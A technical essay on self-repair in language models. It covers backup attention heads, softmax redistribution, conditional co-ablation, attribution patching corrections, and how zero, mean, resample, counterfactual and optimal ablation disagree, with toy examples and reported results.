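An attention head can hide a loss before it produces any output. Its softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so lowering one weight raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters when several positions hold the same information.

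In an example from Edin and colleagues, an attention head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher suppresses only the first or only the second score, its weight moves to the other of those two positions, where the value is the same, and the output is still 1. If the researcher suppresses both, all the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would kill, so stopping one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

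The same problem affects methods that do not remove anything but estimate a score's importance from its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the score changes slightly. Let z be the output logit, aⱼ the score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the rate at which z would change with that weight alone. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σ sₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum covers all other positions k. Raising one score takes weight away from the other positions. If they supply the same information, then gⱼ = gₖ, and the gain at one position cancels the loss at the others.

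Edin and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Call a position significant if its weight is above some small threshold ε, and suppose that g is the same at all significant positions. Their terms then drop out of the sum, and for any significant position j,

|∂z/∂aⱼ| ≤ ε · sⱼ · Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum now covers only the insignificant positions. To see how small this can be, take weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and let g be 1, 1 and 0. The gradient of the first score is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005, although z changes at a rate of 1 with the weight itself. Corrected gradients can recover some of what this hides.

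The proposition assumes that g is exactly equal at the significant positions, which is rare in practice. Edin and colleagues therefore looked for near matches among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and their g values varied by less than 10%. Every input contained such cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These totals depend on the cut-offs, which the researchers chose only so that they could count cases. Llama 3.2 1B provides stronger evidence, because suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

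Redistribution hides the importance of earlier components that help set a later head's attention scores. If one of these components directs the head to a position whose information is also available elsewhere, removing that component may change almost nothing. Redistribution does not hide the removal of a whole head, because replacing a head's output bypasses its softmax.

### Why would a model compensate at all?

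Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for the effect, but it might still strengthen it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. This comparison does not show that dropout caused the difference, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, and the Pythia models do not.

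McGrath and colleagues conjecture another reason: training updates may occasionally break a component, as a kind of natural dropout, which would make backups useful during training. This would explain why a model devotes parameters to coping with the loss of a layer, which never happens in normal use. They report no test of the conjecture. One could look for such breakages in saved copies of a model from different stages of training and check whether backups develop after them.

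Rushing and Nanda favour, with reservations, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. On this view, several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job.

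The behaviour of the backup name-movers fits this hypothesis well. So does a test in which Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the head's own input. The more they added, the more the head's direct effect shrank, as one would expect if the output signals that the work is done. But other heads contribute more under the same treatment, and some do a mixture of both. Induction heads also do not seem to have backups, and the hypothesis does not easily explain circuits that need several steps in a fixed order, such as the one in which S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers. It probably describes some heads and not the whole model.

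A simpler explanation for erasure may be that it is useful in ordinary text. Training heavily penalises confident mistakes. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They suggest such heads may develop to curb overconfidence, or to stop the model from repeating words it has just seen, but have not established either. In both cases, the compensation would be a by-product of something the model does all the time.

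### Properties of the model and artefacts of the test

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that training had built self-repair into the models for its own sake, but became more doubtful when they found that normalisation contributes to it. Ablation can produce combinations of internal values that no text would produce, and training has not prepared the model for them. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair are also accidental.

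The backup heads probably respond to the loss of particular heads, not to disturbance in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in how much damage removing them caused and in how far removing them shifted the output. After removing either the name-movers or a matched group, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each had become. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when the name-movers were removed, but only 40% of the time when a matched group was removed, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

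Ahmad and colleagues also found signs that the response is built into the model. Later units tended to respond more strongly when their input weights lined up more closely with the output of the changed neurons, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The same response appeared before instruction tuning, so it must come from the original training. The researchers replaced the neurons' values with ones that the same neurons have when the model processes real statements. This makes the intervention less artificial, although a natural value can still be out of place when the rest of the run comes from a different prompt.

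Of the four mechanisms, only normalisation produces repair that is mainly an artefact. The model always divides by σ, but the ablation changes σ, and a researcher can prevent this by holding σ at its ordinary value.

Patrawala and colleagues saw neighbouring layers cancel each other in ordinary runs, so erasure is part of how the intact model works. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), such cancellation emerges during training. Removing a component is more useful here than measuring its direct effect, because the direct effect leaves out the cancellation.

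Backup heads are inhibited in the intact model and produce their extra output only after the ablation, so removing the primary heads understates what the primary heads normally do. The ablation does correctly predict that much of a behaviour would survive if someone disabled those heads to suppress it. With redistribution inside attention, the model really does hold duplicate information, and the error comes from removing one copy at a time.

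## How can dormant backup components be found?

Suppose a model receives two inputs, a and b, and outputs the larger one, max(a, b). If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested one input at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Let D be the damage, meaning the ordinary output minus the output after a removal. The interaction between two parts is the damage from removing both, less the damage from removing each one separately:

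I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

The whole effect is an interaction. Interactions can also be negative. If the model outputs the smaller input, min(a, b), then removing either input, or both, lowers the output by 1, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding the effects from the separate tests would count the same drop twice.

In GPT-2 small, the interaction lies between the name-movers and their backups, not within either group. Gong and colleagues measured how much the logit difference fell after each of these removals:

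| Heads removed | Sum of separate damages | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads does slightly less damage than the sum of the damages from removing each of its heads alone. Removing both groups causes damage of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum for their individual heads, and 0.72 of it appears only when both groups are gone. When the same number of random heads are removed together, the damage is about equal to the sum of their individual damages.

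### Two active causes, or one cause and a standby

A different mechanism can give the same results as max(a, b). Suppose that p does the work, that b could also do it, and that p blocks b for as long as p is active:

y = p + c, where c = (1 − p) · b

With p = b = 1, the standby's contribution c is 0 and the output y is 1. If a researcher removes p, c rises to 1 and y stays at 1. Removing only b changes nothing, and removing both brings y to 0. The function max(a, b) gives the same outputs under these removals, but both of its inputs support the output at the same time, like the two soldiers in Pearl's firing squad, whereas here b contributes nothing until p is removed.

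Philosophers call the firing squad a case of overdetermination and the standby a case of preemption. Lawyers commonly ask whether the outcome would have happened without the event, but neither case has a cause under this test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines causes in a way that separates the two cases. He keeps the test but lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values. An event is a cause if, for some choice of variables to hold, changing the event would have prevented the outcome. A combination of events is a cause only if no smaller part of it passes the same test.

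Halpern applies this to a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. Without the lightning, the match would still have started the fire, and holding the match at its actual value does not change that. So neither event is a cause by itself, but each is part of the cause, which is the two events together.

In another of his examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

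In the standby model, c corresponds to Billy's rock hitting the bottle. With c held at 0, removing p lowers the output from 1 to 0, so p is responsible and b is not. Gong and colleagues ran a graded version of this test by removing the name-movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs.

The answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern points out that without variables for whose rock hits the bottle, the rock-throwing story has the same equation as the forest fire. He does not claim to have proved his definition right, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) disputes how the Halpern-Pearl approach distinguishes preemption from overdetermination. For a transformer, the variable to include is what the possible backup contributes in an ordinary run.

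Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classes backup heads as preemption. He adds that nobody had yet found true overdetermination in a large language model, because components with similar effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues later tested come close to overdetermination, because several positions supply the same information at once, but they are scores inside a head, not whole components. The backups in GPT-2 small are not a pure case of preemption either, because they already favour the right name before anything is removed.

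Mueller also writes that single ablations would find the active cause and miss only the standby. This is true when the standby compensates partly. If it compensates fully, as in the toy model, removing p does not change the output, so the test misses both.

Some researchers may accept missing a few components if the search takes less compute. Mueller objects that a model may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case ablating one component at a time would repeatedly miss those kinds. An auditor who wants to know what currently produces a behaviour can concentrate on the active components, but the backups matter just as much when the auditor wants to know whether the behaviour would survive an attempt to disable it.

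### Testing candidates after the primary heads are gone

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that matter more once a known part of the circuit is missing. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name-movers. The method then removes each remaining head u twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without S, and compares the damage:

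score(u) = E(z[S] − z[S, u]) − E(z − z[u])

Here z is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary in the intact model, z[S] is the same list after S is removed, and E measures the size of a change in the logits. Removing a backup does little damage in the intact model and more once S is gone, so the backup's score is positive. The score is zero for an irrelevant head, whose removal does no damage in either state, and for a head whose removal does equal damage in both.

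The size of a change v is

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ · (vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards any shift that all the logits share, since such a shift leaves the probabilities as they were. The weights stop thousands of very improbable words from dominating the result. The researcher does not have to say which answer is right.

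Gong and colleagues prove that some scores computed on the intact model cannot replace this comparison. Their proof uses the standby model with an extra part n that has no influence on the output. Let p, b and n all be 1:

| | Backup b | Irrelevant part n |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Rate at which the output changes with the part | 1 − p = 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
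| Damage from removing it after p | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical, so any score that depends only on those quantities must give b and n the same value. The proof does not cover scores that use relations between components, such as whether two heads tend to be active on the same prompts.

A second result connects the method to interactions. For a primary set of two heads, s and t, the growth in the damage done by removing u is

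D(u after s and t) − D(u) = I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

where I(u, s, t) is the part of the three-way damage that the single effects and the pairs do not explain. With more primary heads the sum includes every interaction between u and any group of them. The method measures the total without working out the terms. On the name circuit this took 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the intact run that both methods need, while measuring each pair separately took 567 and still left out the three-way and higher terms.

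Measuring only the total does not show which primary head a candidate backs up, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel. The score also compares the sizes of two changes, so it equals the size of the interaction total only for a head that is completely dormant in the intact model.

### How well the method works

In the main test, Gong and colleagues supplied the three name-movers and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small on 96 prompts. They reported the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would average 0.5.

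| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of importance | Intact | 0.665 |
| Damage from removing the head | Name-movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 0.941 |
| Activity on the same prompts as the name-movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |
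| Change in direct effect | Both, compared | 0.971 |

Comparing the two states helps, since measuring the damage only after the removal gives 0.758. Using mean ablation (0.974) or resample ablation (0.961) instead of zero ablation changed the result little.

Despite the gap between 0.941 and 0.665, two simple measurements on the intact model find the backups about as well as conditional co-ablation does. Measuring attention to the right name requires the researcher to already know what a name-mover does, but measuring activity on the same prompts does not.

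The change in direct effect has an unfair advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after the same removal. To check that the result did not depend on these labels, Gong and colleagues made a second list, of five dormant heads. They chose these heads by their attention patterns, copying behaviour and small direct effects, without removing anything. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and removing heads one at a time scored 0.444.

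A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have many errors near the top when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. Four of the top eight heads were known backups, as were six of the top twenty. The other four in the top eight may be mistakes or unlabelled backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held all eight top-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. This suggests that the chosen heads contribute some of the repair. But holding the eight heads most active alongside the name-movers lowered the logit difference by 1.97, and only three of those were known backups, so a large drop does not prove that a method has picked the right heads.

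The ranking depends on which heads the analyst removes first, and the groups matched to the name-movers gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the chosen heads could complete a circuit that lacked its backups. They removed the name-movers from the full model and from the circuit, and defined incompleteness as the difference between the two drops in the logit difference. Incompleteness was 0.47 without backups, 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads, and 0.50 after they added eight random heads instead. Adding the eight heads whose removal did the most damage once the name-movers were gone lowered it further, to 0.18, but only one of those eight was a known backup, so a circuit can match the size of the full model's response with the wrong heads.

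In a stricter test, the researchers removed the name-movers along with the chosen heads, then compared the logit difference with the one they got by removing the name-movers along with the known backups. The two values were 0.99 apart on average. The gap was 1.24 when random heads replaced the chosen ones, so the improvement on this measure is modest.

Evidence from outside the name circuit is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12 across twelve combinations of prompt type and primary set, though it was positive in eleven. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models of 160 million to 8 billion parameters, removing the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by the method. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. The ratio averaged 6.7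 over model families, but it was 6.9 when the ten heads were chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model. Removing any heads that matter for the task would raise the ratio, whether or not they were dormant, so the test is poor evidence that the method finds backups in larger models.

### Correcting gradient-based estimates

Removing every component in turn is expensive in a large model. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

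estimated effect = (replacement output − ordinary output) · gradient

The calculation needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how fast the score changes with each component's output. It assumes that the score keeps changing at that rate all the way to the replacement value.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two situations in which this assumption makes an important component look unimportant. One occurs when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position. The softmax is then almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full replacement could move the weight elsewhere. The paper's corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the replacement query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra runs.

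Self-repair can also make a gradient-based estimate of the damage far too low. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and later layers restore 0.90, so the actual damage from removing it is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by 10%, the estimated restoration is 0.99 and the estimated damage is only 0.01.

AtP* therefore repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, each time ignoring everything that passes through that layer's output, and averages the absolute results. In a 12-layer model where one later layer does all the restoring, ignoring that layer gives 1.00. Ignoring the component's own layer gives 0, and ignoring any of the other ten gives 0.01. The method divides the total by 11 instead of 12 to allow for the zero, so the estimate is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. (That this equals the true damage is a coincidence of the numbers, but the component no longer looks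 negligible.)

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts they tried, and AtP* missed fewer of them. The correction for cancellation mattered most for three neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect. The correction helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

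AtP* helps find missed primary components more than missed backups. Ignoring a layer in the gradient amounts to holding that layer at its ordinary output, which is how Halpern's test exposes the active cause. A dormant backup still has almost no effect to estimate, and even a perfect estimate of single removals would be zero for both inputs of max(a, b). AtP* scored 0.665 in the comparison above, but 0.938 when Gong and colleagues computed it before and after removing the name-movers and took the difference. Comparing the two states therefore matters much more than choosing between ablations and gradients, although the gradient version requires knowing which answer is right.

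*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It estimates each head's effect, flags the estimates likely to be wrong, and corrects only those, using a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes along the way. This too improves the estimate of what a single replacement would do.

Edin and colleagues instead change the gradient to approximate a joint removal, because redistribution inside attention makes the ordinary gradient nearly vanish. During the backward pass only, they recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. In the earlier example with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient of the first score was about 0.005. With their temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to 0.031.

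Their method makes two further corrections. It treats the size of the residual stream as fixed, which removes the effect of normalisation. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two quantities are 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180, so setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. The ordinary gradient counts the input once through each quantity and predicts a drop of 360.

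The method averaged 2.13 over eleven combinations of model and task on a public benchmark for finding circuits. The score reflects how much of the model's performance the circuits preserve at different sizes. The best competitor that could run on all eleven combinations averaged 1.56. The two methods were about equal on the benchmark's other measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts.

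The temperature change may account for little of this gain. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three corrections in turn on the related task of finding the input words that matter most to an answer. For Llama 3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, their main score fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the temperature change, to 0.45 without the halving and to 0.36 without the fixed normalisation. They assume that a change upstream affects all of the redundant scores, but acknowledge that if it would affect only one, the single effect is the right one to measure, not the joint effect.

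### What a search can still miss

Conditional co-ablation requires the analyst to already know some primary components, which are hard to find by removal because of self-repair. Measuring direct effects can help find heads that write the answer, but not heads that act through other components. The primary set need not be complete, since the ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name-movers. Including wrong components does more harm. Adding one, two, three or four unrelated heads to the name-movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74.

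Without a primary set, an auditor would have to test combinations of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of all sizes, so nobody can test them all. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group one component at a time. He also recommends taking a component's output from a run where the component is active and inserting it into a run where the component is normally inactive. In max(a, b), starting from a = b = 0, setting either input to 1 raises the output to 1, so this method finds both inputs. The method should work less well for a backup head that the primary heads inhibit, because the head's ordinary output contains little to insert.

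Removing random groups of components could also reveal backups. Kramár and colleagues compare the average damage from groups that contain a component with the average damage from groups that do not, to bound the effects that AtP* may have missed. If each component enters a group with probability q, this comparison gives q for each input of max(a, b), although removing either input alone has no effect. Kramár and colleagues treat such contributions from interactions as error in the estimate, but they are useful for finding backups. These contributions are small when q is small, and a larger q disrupts more of the model at once.

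A backup may have its own backup. In max(a, b, c) with all three inputs at 1, removing a and then either b or c leaves the output at 1 because the other remains. Conditional co-ablation with a as the primary set would therefore give both b and c a score of zero, leaving a greedy search no basis for adding either. With random groups, the signal shrinks to q², which is 0.01 for q = 0.1.

Real backups may be easier to find, since those in GPT-2 small respond gradually and compensate only partly. An analyst can then add the heads found so far to the primary set and run the method again, reusing the measurements from the intact model. But if the first round finds nothing, there may be no backup, or there may be two that each compensate when the other is removed.

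## Why do zero, mean and resample ablation disagree?

The value that replaces an ablated component's output can determine whether the component looks important. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and the next step subtracts 10, so the model's output is −1 or +1. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0, so the model always outputs −10. This is off by 9 or 11, for a mean squared error of (81 + 121) / 2 = 101. Mean ablation sets the component's output to its average, 10, so the model outputs 0 and the mean squared error is 1. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a randomly drawn prompt, so the model is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for a mean squared error of 2.

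The component distinguishes two kinds of prompt, and all three substitutes remove that distinction. The errors differ because of what else the substitutes change. When the next step only adds or subtracts, the error from a constant substitute c is

error = variance + (c − average)²

The variance here is 1, so zero ablation gives 1 + 10² = 101. Nearly all of that comes from the distance between 0 and 10, which doesn't help distinguish the prompts. Resampling gives twice the variance, or 2, because the original value and its replacement both vary.

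### What each method deletes and keeps

Write A(x) for the component's ordinary output on prompt x, and model(x, a) for the model's output on x when a researcher sets the component to a. The five kinds of ablation are then:

- Zero: model(x, 0)
- Mean: model(x, E[A(X)]), where E is the average over a chosen set of prompts
- Resample: model(x, A(x′)), where x′ is another prompt, drawn at random from the set
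- Counterfactual: model(x, A(π(x))), where π(x) is the prompt matched to x
- Optimal: model(x, a*), where a* is the constant a that minimises E[loss(model(X, a), model(X))]

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the intact and ablated models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two agree exactly. No formula gives a*, so they start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent.

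*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average and δ(x) is the deviation from it on a particular prompt. The same split helps to compare all five methods:

| Ablation | Constant part μ | Prompt-specific part δ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| Mean | Keeps it | Deletes it |
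| Resample | Keeps it | Puts in δ(x′) from an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | Keeps it | Puts in δ(π(x)), which preserves whatever the matched prompts share |
| Optimal | Puts in a* | Deletes it |

Zero ablation is the only one of the five that shows what happens when a component is switched off. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it for that reason, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. The usual objection is that 0 is an arbitrary value to the rest of the network. Li and Janson point out that it would not be arbitrary in a model trained with dropout, where later parts learn to treat 0 as a missing signal. But dropout also encourages the model to spread each function over many components, which makes any one of them harder to study.

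Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the averaged prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are used. On the name task, every prompt calls for a name, so averaging over those prompts preserves the signal that leads the model to produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues therefore recommended zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include the source of that signal, and mean ablation to anyone interested only in which name the model produces. A reader objected that a mean over general web text would remove the signal too, and Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. A report of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies which prompts were averaged.

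The number of prompts in the average also matters. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a handful of prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over many prompts only destroys information. Li and Janson averaged separately at each token position, but only their longest prompt reached the last position. The average there would have been that prompt's own value, so they pooled the later positions.

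### Averages that never occur

Now let a component output −1 or +1, equally often, and let the next step square it. The model's output is 1 either way, so the sign makes no difference. Resampling correctly gives an error of 0. Mean ablation sets the component to 0, the output becomes 0² = 0, and the error is 1. The component never outputs 0 in the intact model, and the error shows only how the next step handles a value it never receives. (Zero ablation gives the same result here, since the average is 0. Optimal ablation would choose −1 or +1 and give no error.)

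*Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up of a method for testing explanations of model behaviour, prefers resampling partly for this reason. It describes a model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when one unimportant module's output is set to its average, a value that training never constrained. Mean ablation therefore worsens predictions that were already too high, which makes the module look useful, and improves predictions that were too low, which makes it look harmful.

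Resampling has a weakness of its own, which a participant in the online exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation* put briefly: it biases the model towards one particular wrong output. Another participant suggested that mean and resample ablation are both cheap approximations to a third quantity, the average output over all replacements:

Mean ablation: model(x, E[A(X′)])

Average over replacements: E[model(x, A(X′))]

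Averaging the outputs over replacements gives the same result as mean ablation if the later computation is linear. In the subtracting model, averaging over both replacements gives 0 and an error of 1, as mean ablation does. In the squaring model, it gives 1 and no error, as resampling does. Averaging the outputs therefore avoids both the doubled variance of resampling and the impossible value of mean ablation, but it needs many runs for each prompt.

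*Causal scrubbing* gives another argument for resampling, based on backup modules. Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. If a researcher sets M2 to zero, or to a mean that happens to be zero, M3 compensates and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling makes M2 still appear active, so M3 stays off and the model's performance drops. This would avoid the problem of self-repair if real backups worked like M3, but the strong compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured in Chinchilla 7B occurred under resample ablation.

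### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson trace the disagreement between methods to two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components would have used, and only this damage measures what the ablated component contributed. The other kind, which they call spoofing, inserts misleading information.

Suppose a researcher replaces a name-mover head's output on the sentence about Mary and John with its output on a sentence about Anna and Tom. This deletes the head's support for "Mary" and inserts support for "Anna". The damage may come from the model processing the prompt as if it were the other one. It may also come from a conflict, because the other heads still carry information about Mary and John, and the later layers were not trained on that mixture.

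Inserting misleading information can raise a model's loss far more than deleting information. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. Resample ablation makes this swap on half of its draws, so its average loss is infinite too.

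Li and Janson think the more familiar complaint about ablation, that it pushes the model into states no text would produce, is too blunt. The value of one neuron can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any change to a component creates an unnatural combination. Some unnatural values do no harm, because they affect the later computation just as the original would. In the two-input classifier, the inserted value is natural but the result is still misleading.

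How much a resampled value conflicts with the prompt it is put into depends on how alike the prompts are. Li and Janson compared the name task with another standard test, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the year prompts follow one template, so a resampled value comes from a sentence with nearly the same word at every position. The name prompts follow several templates, so a resampled value may come from the middle of a different clause. Resampling did relatively more damage on the name task than on the year task.

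Counterfactual ablation reduces this conflict, since the matched prompt shares all but a few tokens with the original. It also gives the component only values that it takes on some actual input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives this as a reason for using it. But somebody has to write the matched prompts, and many behaviours have no obvious match. Li and Janson's example is "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so swapping outputs position by position would put the output for "a" where the output for "city" belongs. An auditor who wants to test a general tendency on ordinary text will often face this problem.

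The matched prompt also determines what the test measures. With three unrelated names in the store sentence, the substitute carries the information that no name has occurred twice, rather than simply lacking information about the prompt. Because the matched prompt depends on the original, the substitute may also contain information about the original that helps the model with the task.

### The least harmful constant

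Optimal ablation is based on Li and Janson's view of importance, which concerns how well the model could have done on the task without the component, with everything else left unchanged. "Without" means that the component's substitute must not depend on the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation meet this condition, but counterfactual ablation does not. "Could have" means that importance is measured using whichever of these substitutes does the least damage. If two substitutes carry no information about the prompt and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from losing the component's information.

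To follow their proof that optimal ablation yields the smallest loss, let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when the component is fixed at a.

1. Take any method that draws its substitute independently of the prompt. The prompts on which it happens to draw the value a are an ordinary sample of prompts, so the average loss on them is g(a).
2. The method's overall loss is therefore an average of g(a) over the values it draws.
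3. By definition, no value of g(a) is below g(a*), so no average of such values is below g(a*) either.

In the subtracting model, g(9) and g(11) are both 2, so resampling gives 2. The constant 10 gives g(10) = 1, which is the minimum. Mean and optimal ablation are the same in this model because the next step is linear and the loss is a squared error. Step 1 fails when the substitute depends on the prompt. A substitute that always matched the original value, 9 or 11, would have no error. Counterfactual ablation can therefore produce a smaller loss than optimal ablation.

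Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the name task to see how much the choice of ablation method matters in a real model. They included a variant, here called counterfactual mean, that uses the average over the matched prompts.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
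|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation is about a ninth of the loss under zero ablation and a third of the loss under mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right that the excess comes entirely from inserting a substitute value, most of the loss that the older methods measure at a typical component is damage done by the substitute. The methods also rank components differently. The rank correlation between zero ablation and ablation with matched prompts is 0.590, so an auditor would get a noticeably different order of heads from each.

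Li and Janson compare optimal ablation against counterfactual ablation because they consider the latter the best of the earlier methods where good matches exist. Agreement between the two is a reason to trust optimal ablation, but not proof that either is right. Their losses are close for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation. Most of that gap must come from a minority of components with the largest counterfactual losses, which an auditor would care about most.

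The hand-built name circuit provides another argument for optimal ablation. When Li and Janson used optimal ablation to disable everything outside a circuit, the best circuit of the same size that their search found had a loss only 29% below that of the hand-built one. With other kinds of ablation, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% below that of the hand-built one. Wang and colleagues had chosen their heads by working out what each one does, so a test in which their circuit scores close to the best is more believable than one in which it scores poorly.

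### Does the kindest substitute understate importance?

A critic could object that any component will look dispensable if its replacement is chosen favorably enough. Whether that objection is fair depends partly on what the auditor wants to know. Optimal ablation treats a component as important only for the information it carries about the prompt. A component that supplied the same indispensable value on every prompt would score zero, because the optimal constant would be that value. This is sensible for an auditor trying to find where the model chooses between Mary and John, but misleading for one who plans to delete the component from a working model, because deletion would also remove the value the model needs.

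Backups make the objection more serious. Suppose a component outputs two numbers: the answer s, which is −1 or +1 equally often, and a marker that is always 1. A backup can also work out s, but contributes only as far as the marker is missing:

output = s + (1 − marker) · s

The backup contributes nothing in the intact model. The damage from replacing the component's two numbers is:

| Ablation | Values put in | Output | Mean squared error |
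|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | s′ and 1 | s′ | 2 |
| Zero | 0 and 0 | s | 0 |
| Optimal | 0 and 0 | s | 0 |

Optimal ablation assigns the component no importance, even though it normally performs the whole task, because the least harmful constant is the one that activates the backup. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may draw on mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely to be a large problem, since a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small, the model they tested, are evidence against that assumption.

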